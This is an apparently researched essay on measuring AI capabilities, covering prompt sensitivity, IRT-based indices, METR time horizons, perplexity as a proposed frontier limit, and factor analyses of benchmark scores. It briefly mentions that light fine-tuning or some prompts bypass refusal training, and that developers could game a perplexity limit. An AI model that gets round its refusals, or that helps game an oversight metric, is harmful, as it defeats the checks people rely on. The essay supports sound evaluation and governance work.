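Some models succeed at a task only when the prompt is worded in one particular way. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, reports that trivial changes to a prompt, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, can shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, one suitable set of conditions is enough, so a model that succeeds reliably with one wording has the capability. But the capability is not very available in Kikkert's sense, and a user who doesn't know the wording can't count on it. The tester must also check that the wording doesn't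 give away the answers and that it works on new items. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 wordings on a ten-item true-or-false test and the model is only guessing. Each wording has a 1 in 1,024 chance of full marks, so on average about one will get them by luck.

Mandelkern describes two natural ideas about ability, that doing something shows you are able to do it and that ability requires control. They conflict when a model succeeds once in a hundred tries. Harding and Sharadin side with control, because a program that produces random text will occasionally answer any question correctly. But a 1% success rate can be far better than luck. Someone guessing a six-digit code would succeed once in a million tries, so a model that finds it once in a hundred must have some of what the task requires. It also matters whether the model always solves the same 1% of items, which would be a narrow capability,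 or solves every item 1% of the time. In the second case, a program that can recognise correct answers could pick out the successes from repeated tries. With 100 independent tries per item, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 500 it is over 99%, though that reliable capability belongs to the model and the checking program together.

Whether a model should be tested with a tool depends on which capability the test is meant to measure. A model that multiplies large numbers only with a calculator is part of a system that can multiply. The model itself recognises what needs multiplying, enters the right numbers and uses the result. Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute over letter-pattern puzzles, on which models did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One team saw this as evidence that the models lacked a general capability for analogy. Another replied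 that the shuffled puzzles required counting, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Such a tool removes an obstacle in a test of analogy, as sign language did for Nim, but in a test of counting it would do the counting for the model.

Finally, a model may be able to do a task but decline. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, often using people's preferences between possible answers. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries a task, not whether it succeeds when it tries. A little further training can undo the refusals, and some prompts bypass them. On this account, the model still has the capability but a low propensity to use it. If a filter blocked every harmful output, the system as a whole would lack the capability, but the model inside it would still have it.

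Perfect refusal, where no prompt could ever make the model try, is a problem for the definition. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems odd to credit it with a capability that nothing can bring out. Harding and Sharadin mention a possible repair, which is to require that the model have some realistic chance of taking an action that would lead to success. A perfect refuser would then lack the capability.

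A tester who sees a model only refuse a task can't tell whether it would have succeeded had it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest training the model a little more on the task. If it then succeeds, and the extra training was very small compared with the training used to build it, it probably had the capability already. Failure would be weaker evidence that the capability is missing, because a different method might have worked. *The Singapore Consensus* states that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

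## Measures that use a single number

Testing each capability separately takes a lot of work, and anyone following hundreds of models over several years would rather have one number. The best argument for using one is that individual benchmarks become less informative as models approach the maximum score. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the newsletter Understanding AI gives scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93%, and the last small rise is a poor measure of how much the models improved. A scale that doesn't depend on any one benchmark could continue to measure progress. It may also lose less detail than expected, because models mostly rank in a similar order on different benchmarks, as Zhu found.

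### Item response theory

The most developed scale of this kind adapts item response theory, a family of statistical models from human testing. Testers face a circular problem. To know how good a test-taker is, they must know how hard the items were, but their main evidence that an item is hard is that good test-takers fail it. Item response theory estimates both together. In a common version, the chance of success follows the S-shaped curve that the previous section used for capabilities,

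P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

with θ as the test-taker's level, b as the item's difficulty and a as the slope. If a is 1, the chance rises from 50% at the item's difficulty to 73% one unit above it and 88% two units above it.

The tester starts with only a table of right and wrong answers and finds the levels, difficulties and slopes that make that table most probable. Because the difficulties are on the same scale as the levels, two people can answer different items and still get comparable results. Some computerised exams rely on this to give harder questions to candidates who are doing well.

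### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same curve to whole benchmarks. A model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α should score

σ(α(C − D)).

The fit used average scores instead of answers to individual questions, which are unavailable for many benchmarks. The data consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fitting program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusted them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and real scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

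Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to place the benchmarks on a common scale. If every slope is 1, and model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark while model B scores 88%, then B is two units above A. On a hard benchmark, B scores 50% and model C scores 88%, so C is two units above B. The method therefore puts C four units above A, even though they were never tested on the same benchmark. It predicts that C would score 98% on the easy benchmark and A would score 12% on the hard one. If B were unusually good at the hard benchmark, however, the method would underestimate both that benchmark's difficulty and C's capability. Ho and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, so that each link between benchmarks is based on more scores.

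The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary, and so is the size of a unit. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an older benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

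One number per model reproduces benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores, though the fit had used those same scores. A better test used METR's time horizon, a measure built from separate data. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models to fit a line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from the capability index, then tested it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. The index therefore contains general information that a typical benchmark lacks.

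A single overall score hides specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall score predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Researchers have called this pattern "Claudiness", and the next section examines it. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, so a buyer who wants help with mathematics can see when a model scores, for example, 160 in mathematics and 155 overall.

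The choice of benchmarks also partly determines what counts as general capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. Small gaps between scores mean little, too. In Epoch AI's table of leading models, GPT-5.2 Pro scores 155.1 (uncertainty range 153.0 to 157.2) and GPT-5.3 Codex scores 156.2 (153.7 to 159.7).

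Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That is an assumption of the formula and not something the data can confirm. Suppose researchers replaced every capability C with e^C and every difficulty D with e^D, and called the new values c and d. The predicted score would become

c^α / (c^α + d^α),

which gives exactly the same number for every model on every benchmark. But levels of 1, 2 and 3 on the old scale are 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the new one, so two equal steps have become a small step and a large one. Both scales fit the evidence equally well.

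### Time horizon

METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a person. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, using the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty. The horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. A model with that horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a person that long, though it may need far less time itself.

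METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on METR's early-2026 update, puts the doubling time for the newer models in METR's data at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. At that pace, horizons would grow from Opus 4.5's level to about 50 hours in a year. Checking such a figure requires many tasks that would take a person a week or more, and people have to complete them too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's review from November, reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

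METR's time horizon is good for showing a trend to people who have never seen a benchmark, and for comparing models released years apart. It is much less suitable for predicting how long a job an employer can hand over to a model. A model fails half of its attempts at tasks as long as its horizon, and the horizon alone does not show how much shorter the tasks must be before failures become rare. Two models could both have a horizon of five hours while one completes 80% of one-hour tasks and the other 95%. The number also depends on whom METR times, since a programmer who knows a project may finish in an hour what takes a newcomer a day. In addition, length is only one of the things that make a task hard.

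*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on real work inside AI companies. For an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being much messier than benchmark tasks. But part of it may come from errors in converting ECI scores into horizons. Naam's figures are better evidence against reading a horizon as the length of a real job than against METR's measurements of its own tasks.

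An extra hour doubles a one-hour time horizon but adds only 1% to a hundred-hour one, so METR and its readers count doublings instead. Doublings may not be equal gains either. Suppose a model has a 1% chance in each hour of work of making a mistake it cannot recover from. It will complete about half of all 69-hour tasks, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. Halving the risk to 0.5% doubles the horizon to 138 hours. A model that learned to find and fix almost all its mistakes could gain several doublings from that one improvement, while an earlier doubling might have required learning many separate skills.

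The same progress also looks different in hours than in ECI points. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, ten points would turn a 15-minute horizon into one hour, or a 10-hour horizon into 40 hours. Both gains are ten points on the index, but the first adds 45 minutes and the second adds 30 hours.

### Perplexity

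Perplexity needs no tasks at all. Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises problems and receives rewards for good results. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, gives the formula for the underlying quantity, the pretraining loss, on a text of T tokens:

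loss = −(1/T) Σ log₂ p(xₜ | earlier tokens).

The loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability is always one in four, the loss is 2 bits per token. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss, in this case 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower loss is better, and a better predictor can also compress the text into fewer bits. Companies usually report the loss under the name log-perplexity.

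In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a shared metric for AI developers. Pachocki argues that the field's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Developers could agree not to go below a certain loss until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Perplexity has advantages for this purpose because it does not hit a ceiling as a benchmark does, it responds to small improvements, and a company can compute it on private text that no model has seen.

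Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within two weeks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to it as the basis for a limit, mainly because it takes no account of reinforcement learning. The Japanese news page oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces his comparison of four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
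|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model by this index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

Kaplan's evidence against using a single number comes from a single-number index, Anthropic's adaptation of the ECI. Benchmark-based indices may overstate the capabilities of models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI checked four measures for the speed-up in progress that came with such models, and found it on three. The exception was WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of setting. o3's lead over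 GPT-4.5 may therefore be smaller than the index indicates, though a gap of 12 points is too large to dismiss.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress perplexity misses. The data covered 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A simple formula using only loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in their ECI scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would hold exactly, since companies under a limit would put more effort into everything else. The result supports Kaplan's objection but also shows that loss is still a useful measure of capability.

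Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game a limit. They would want to worsen a model's loss without making it less capable, the reverse of the usual temptation with benchmarks. In Ivanov's deliberately silly example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be as capable as any other. Kaplan mentions subtler ways, such as changing the training method. His third objection is that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier.

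Companies cannot yet compare their levels of loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that differences in training data and in how models divide text into tokens affect the result. OpenAI and Anthropic also each measured loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two companies' losses fell but cannot tell which company's model predicts better.

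A bit is the same size at every point on the scale, but it measures prediction rather than capability. Suppose one token in a thousand can be predicted only by following a difficult proof. A model that raises its probability for those tokens from 10% to 90% has become much more capable, yet its average loss falls by only 0.003 bits per token. Slightly better predictions of punctuation could lower the loss by the same amount. A model with a lower loss can also answer fewer questions correctly. On questions with two options, a model that always assigns a probability of 51% to the right option gets every question right, with an average loss of 0.97 bits. Another model assigns the right option 99% on nine questions out of ten and 40% on the tenth. It gets only 90% of the questions right, but its average loss is 0.15 bits.

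### Whether capability has a unit

AI progress accelerated at different times on the three measures. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to grow nearly twice as fast in April 2024, and that time horizons also began to rise faster that year. The perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed in that period, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of 13 OpenAI models, reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

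One explanation is specific to OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), an online comment on the analysis, gw argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. The drop would then be partly OpenAI catching up, but this would not explain why capability indices showed no matching break. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

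Early thermometers raised a similar problem. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol one can agree at two fixed points and disagree in between, because the liquids' expansion rates vary differently with temperature. More readings could not show which thermometer's degrees marked equal steps in temperature. Physicists settled the matter with a theory of heat that defines temperature without reference to any liquid. Nobody has a theory of that kind for capability, so claims that a system is "twice as capable" or that progress is steady have no fixed meaning. Rankings and predicted scores do not need such a theory, because they stay the same when researchers stretch or compress the scale.

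A smooth change of scale also cannot remove a sudden break in a trend. If loss really did begin to fall seven times as fast in early 2026 while the indices continued at their earlier rate, the choice of units could not explain the difference. The measures would have to be measuring different properties of the models.

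## Whether benchmark scores reflect one capability or several

A single index works as well as it does because AI models rank in much the same order on very different benchmarks. The scores may all reflect one capability, or several separate ones that have improved together. Psychologists have debated the same question about people for more than a century. Researchers now apply psychologists' statistical methods to AI, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

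### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that people differ in a single underlying property, which he called g, for general intelligence. The average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

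Principal component analysis condenses a table of scores into fewer numbers. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between test-takers. The second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on.

Suppose every pair of Zhu's twelve benchmarks correlated at exactly 0.79, their average. Researchers first rescale each test so that its scores have a variance (a standard measure of spread) of 1, which gives twelve tests a total of 12. No test now differs from any other, so the best sum weights them all equally. With the weights scaled in the usual way, its variance is 1 for a test's own spread plus 0.79 for each of the eleven others. The first component therefore carries

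(1 + 11 × 0.79) / 12 = 9.69 / 12, or about 81%

of the total. In Zhu's data it carried 79.4%. A figure like that can sound like fresh evidence of a single capability, but it mostly restates the average correlation. It also depends on the number of tests, since even four tests with nothing in common have a first component that carries at least 25%.

Factor analysis instead assumes that each score is the sum of a part due to one or more shared factors and a part specific to that test. In the example, a single factor that correlates at 0.89 with every test would produce the correlation of 0.79 between each pair of tests, because 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.79. This general factor would account for 79% of the variation. The first principal component accounts for 81% because it also includes a little of the variation specific to individual tests.

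Researchers still have to decide how many factors to keep. A common method is parallel analysis, which compares the variance of each component with the variance of the matching component from a table of random numbers of the same size. Zhu's first component had a variance of 9.53, above the 1.79 that random data would rarely exceed. The second had a variance of 0.91, below its limit of 1.57, so Zhu kept only the first.

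### How many factors researchers have found

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) began with 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-copies until 591 remained. They assembled twelve tests from existing benchmarks to represent four human abilities: reasoning about unfamiliar problems, mathematical knowledge, reading, and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40 to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac had also expected a separate factor for each of the four abilities, but a statistical model with those factors produced impossible results, such as negative variances. They found only one additional factor, a weaker one that the knowledge and reading tests shared.

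The choice of tests partly explains why models' scores correlate more strongly than people's. The three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were close to one test counted three times. None of the twelve tests measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, which broad human test batteries include. People's scores also correlate more strongly when the tests are all verbal, at 0.55 to 0.60. Models can also answer thousands of questions without tiring, which makes their scores less noisy. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63.

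More recent models show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks: comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. Together these accounted for 82% of the variation. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. With so few models, the statistical fit was poor, at 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.95. A second method, better suited to small samples, gave a similar grouping.

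The best evidence for separate factors in that study comes from instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions. Tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). If there were only one capability, the same training could not both raise and lower it. But the tuned models may also have differed from the others in other ways, and most of the language-modelling tasks used the same scoring method, which could make their scores correlate more closely with one another than with scores on the other tasks.

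The number of factors also depends on the rule for keeping them. Zhu cites a study by Maimon and colleagues that found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. That study used a looser rule, which keeps any component that accounts for more variance than a single test. These counts need not match, because they come from different models, benchmarks and rules.

### Small factors can still help prediction

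A factor can be too small to pass parallel analysis and still contain useful information. Zhu tested this with four benchmarks of work-like tasks, such as professional assignments and banking procedures, withholding each in turn and predicting its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the withheld scores, while three factors accounted for 81%. The three factors were also slightly better, on average, at predicting the eight benchmarks that were not work-like.

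Those results came from linear models, which add up the factors, each multiplied by a fixed weight. With tree-based models, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no thresholds, the three factors instead did worse than the simple average on all four work-like benchmarks. The linear result deserves more trust, because the tree-based models made larger errors with either input and probably had too little data, with only 96 model configurations. Even so, the three factors' advantage in the linear models is only four percentage points.

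Parallel analysis is the stricter of the two tests, because a second factor must be larger than chance would produce, which is hard in a small table. To improve a prediction, the factor only has to contain some information that the average lacks. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway and adjusted for release date, they corresponded roughly to work-like tasks, academic knowledge and hard physics problems. But the third factor correlated at about 0.7 with each of the other two, so the factors were far from independent.

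### Release date and model size

Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Benchmark scores have a similar problem, since newer models tend to be better at everything. If release date accounted for 60% of the variation on each of five benchmarks and nothing else connected them, every pair would correlate at 0.6, and the first principal component would account for (1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5, or 68%, of the total variance. Five unrelated skills, each improved by separate work, would appear to share a strong general factor.

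The assumption of 60% is realistic. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in 19 models' scores on each of five benchmarks. Krakauer subtracted the score that each model's release date would predict and repeated the analysis on what remained. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) did much the same with model size on 19 sets of reasoning problems, and Zhu adjusted for release date.

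| Study | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | model size | average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | release date | average correlation | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Krakauer | release date | first component's share of all variation | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | release date | first factor's share of common variation | 74.5% | 59.6% |

Common variation is the part of the variation in scores that benchmarks share. Zhu's fall of 14.9 points is very uncertain, with a range from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Still, in all three studies, among models of similar age or size, those that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on the others.

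These adjustments can also remove too much. If a single capability has improved over the years, subtracting the effect of release date removes part of that capability's effect on scores, along with any coincidental trends. The adjusted figures therefore show only whether models from about the same time rank in the same order across benchmarks, which is what a buyer choosing between current models needs to know.

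Kearns also reports a larger fall, from 72% to 41%, in the largest factor's share of common variation. The statistical model that gave 41% included model size and stretched the scoring scale near its ends, but stretching the scale alone also gave 41%, so including size did not cause the fall. When Zhu stretched most of the benchmark scales in a similar way, the first factor's share rose to 92%. A factor's share therefore depends partly on the units of the scores.

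### Signs of specialisation

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It accounted for 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four later models, some of them trained to reason at length.

The last figure is weak evidence, because four models are too few for parallel analysis on four benchmarks. In the other analyses Krakauer tested, no second component was larger than expected by chance. Saturation is also a simpler explanation for at least part of the decline. As benchmarks saturate, the differences between the leading models become largely noise, which does not correlate from one benchmark to another.

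Krakauer also argues that models gain one kind of capability at the expense of another. After the first component was removed from five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero. If one is above zero, the others must on average be below it. When the five remainders have equal variance, their average correlation must be about −1/4, whether or not there is a trade-off.

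The pattern of positive correlations is more informative, because the arithmetic does not determine which pairs stay positive. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school mathematics with programming. This suggests some specialisation, but the analysis covered only 19 models.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a specialisation that is easier to recognise. In the data behind the Epoch index, the first component accounted for about half the variation, with positive weights on all the benchmarks listed. That is well below the 80 or 90% in other studies, perhaps because Epoch's benchmarks are more varied and include games, images and computer use. The second component, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness", was high for models that were good at long tasks with tools but relatively bad at images and very hard mathematics.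 The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

Claudiness was barely large enough to distinguish from noise. Epoch AI had also filled gaps in the table with estimates based on similar models, which could exaggerate patterns shared by models from one company. But the component fits Anthropic's known emphasis on programming and long tasks, so it is unlikely to be pure chance.

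### One deep capability or many improved together

A general factor can arise without a single cause. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed this in 1916 with a model in which every test draws on many small, independent abilities. Suppose there are 100 abilities, all equally important, and each test uses a random 79. Any two tests will share about 62, or 79% of the abilities each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.79. The result is a general factor as strong as the one in Zhu's data, even though the model includes no general ability. Other theories of human intelligence hold that abilities help one another develop, which would also make test scores correlate.

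Scores on different AI benchmarks can also be correlated for reasons that have no close human parallel. Krakauer points out that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that companies work to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks. A company with more money can buy more computing power, data and specialists, and so improve many separate skills at once.

Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability has to be developed separately, but developers do so because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. AI history has examples of each pattern. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, could do nothing else, while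 early language models became better at many language tasks just by learning to predict more text.

The difference matters most for tasks that developers haven't trained their models to do. In a deep world, a higher score on today's benchmarks would be good evidence that a model will also do better on an unfamiliar task, whereas in a contingent world it might only mean that the developer had prepared the model for more of the familiar ones. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's models succeeded at long tasks without doing equally well in advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data possibly stronger evidence. Both observations are also compatible with a mixture, in which general improvements help everywhere and specialised work adds to them.

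To tell whether benchmark scores reflect one capability or several, Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that was not in their training and seeing whether the scores follow the general factor. It notes, however, that outsiders do not know what the training contained, so they cannot tell what is unusual for a model.

A small experiment by Haznitrama and colleagues comes close. They gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people: completing a pattern of shapes, searching boxes without repeating mistakes, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The models' average result correlated at 0.86 with their average on eleven ordinary benchmarks, as the deep view would predict, but the correlation was only 0.09 for the version of the pattern test that used images. That could mean the ordinary benchmarks miss something, but with at most ten models the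 true correlation could be as high as 0.7. The pattern test is also not very unusual, since its format is a classic one and its images came from a public dataset.

### Four axes with human baselines

The case against a single number is much stronger when people are scored on the same scale as models. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single number can rank people and models correctly on both tests.

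A version of the Epoch index from September 2026 therefore gives every test-taker four levels instead of one. The test-takers include nine groups of people, from the average person to committees of experts. The expected score on a benchmark follows the S-shaped curve σ from the previous section:

score = c + (1 − c) · σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b).

As before, θ stands for level and b for difficulty. Each a measures how much the benchmark depends on the corresponding level, and c is the score from guessing. The formula adds the four parts, so a high level on one axis can compensate for a low level on another. That may be unrealistic for a task that needs two capabilities at once, but a version without compensation did not reach a stable answer.

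The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depended most clearly on each: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks that an AI system works through by itself), and legacy question answering (mostly older benchmarks). The four-axis model predicted withheld scores much better than a one-axis version.

The result depends heavily on assumptions, because only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score. Very different sets of axes therefore fit the data about equally well, and repeated runs disagreed. The researchers added two assumptions, known as priors. One required experts to be at least as good as less skilled people on every axis, and the other made it likely, but not certain, that each new release in a family of models would improve on the last. All ten runs then produced the same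 axes, but four still placed the groups of people differently from the other six. The best models at the end of August 2026 were below the average person on the puzzle axis in those four runs and above in the rest.

No leading model had been tested on the benchmarks that best define the legacy axis, so recent models' levels on that axis come mainly from the assumption that new releases improve on earlier ones. The four axes are one reasonable description of sparse data, and a fuller table of scores could produce different axes. The opposite strengths of people and models are better established, because they are visible in the raw scores.

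### Capabilities that factor analysis cannot find

Factor analysis can find patterns only in the benchmarks researchers include. If they added a thirteenth benchmark to the twelve in the first example, and it tested a real capability unrelated to the rest, the first component would still carry 75% of the variation. The new benchmark would form its own component with a variance of 1, which parallel analysis would discard because random data of about the same size can produce a component with a variance of 1.57. With three benchmarks for the new capability, correlated at 0.79 with one another, the component would have a variance of 2.58 and parallel analysis would keep it. A finding of "one factor" may therefore mean only that researchers have not built enough tests of other capabilities.

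The method also misses any capability on which the models do not differ, because a factor describes only differences between models. Nearly all current models write grammatical English, so a grammar test would give them almost equal scores and contribute nothing to a factor, although grammar is essential to most of what they do. A test of a capability that every model lacks would also contribute nothing.

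Even when a factor is real, researchers have to name it by looking at the benchmarks that depend on it, and they do not always agree. Burnell and colleagues found that GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, belonged to their reasoning factor. Krakauer grouped it with programming under "execution", separate from a reasoning group of harder mathematics and science. HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the likeliest continuation of a short description, was one of Ilić and Gignac's three tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, but in the three-factor study it belonged to the comprehension factor. The correlations cannot settle such disagreements because they contain no information about what the questions require.

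## Measuring capabilities by what each item demands

Factor analysis starts from scores, and researchers then have to guess what each factor is. Researchers can also start by rating how much reasoning, knowledge or attention each item requires, then use a system's successes and failures to estimate how much of each it has. An item's ratings are called its demands, and together they make up its demand profile.

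This approach also works for a single model. Factors can change whenever new models are added to the group, but an item's demands stay the same whichever model is tested.

### Measurement layouts

Burden and colleagues proposed an early method of this kind in *Inferring capabilities from task performance with Bayesian triangulation* (2023). The tester writes a statistical model, called a measurement layout, of how a system's capabilities and an item's demands determine the chance of success. The tester then uses Bayesian inference to estimate the capabilities from the system's results, starting with a probability for each possible capability level and raising the probability of the levels that best explain the results.

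Suppose a simulated robot has to find food, and the tester thinks its vision and its navigation are each equally likely to be good or poor. The robot succeeds 90% of the time if it is good at everything an item requires, and 10% of the time otherwise. It first fails an item that requires both. The chance of poor vision and the chance of poor navigation each rise from 50% to 64%, because the failure doesn't show which was lacking. The robot then succeeds on an item that requires only navigation. The chance of poor navigation falls to 17%, and the chance of poor vision rises to 83%, although the second item did not involve vision.

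A layout can therefore separate capabilities that most items mix, as long as different items mix them differently. But experts have to write the layout and rate the items, which is laborious. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to remove most of that labour by writing general rating scales and having a language model apply them. *Nature* published a revised version in 2026. The method and its set of rated items are known as ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

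### The rating scales

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive capabilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, attention, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's minds. The team adapted these from a list of fourteen abilities that Hernández-Orallo helped compile, leaving out those that can't be tested with text, such as hearing, and splitting some of the rest. Five more scales are for knowledge of the natural, social, applied and formal sciences and of everyday life.

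The remaining two scales measure extraneous demands, which make an item harder without requiring more of any capability. Atypicality is how unlikely the item, or something like it, is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks. A model may have memorised the answer to a typical item. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to finish the item. Ten easy sums in one question require no more mathematical skill than one sum, but they give a system ten chances to make a mistake. ADeLe also records a third extraneous property, unguessability, as a percentage. A multiple-choice question with four options has an unguessability of 75%, because a random guess is wrong three times in four.

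Each of the 18 scales runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+. The levels refer to people. An item is at level 3 if a random group of 1,000 people would have a 95% chance of including someone who could solve it. If p is the share of people who can solve the item, then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.95,

which gives a p of about 0.3%, or three people in a thousand. At level 4 the group is 10,000 people and the share is three in ten thousand. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study.

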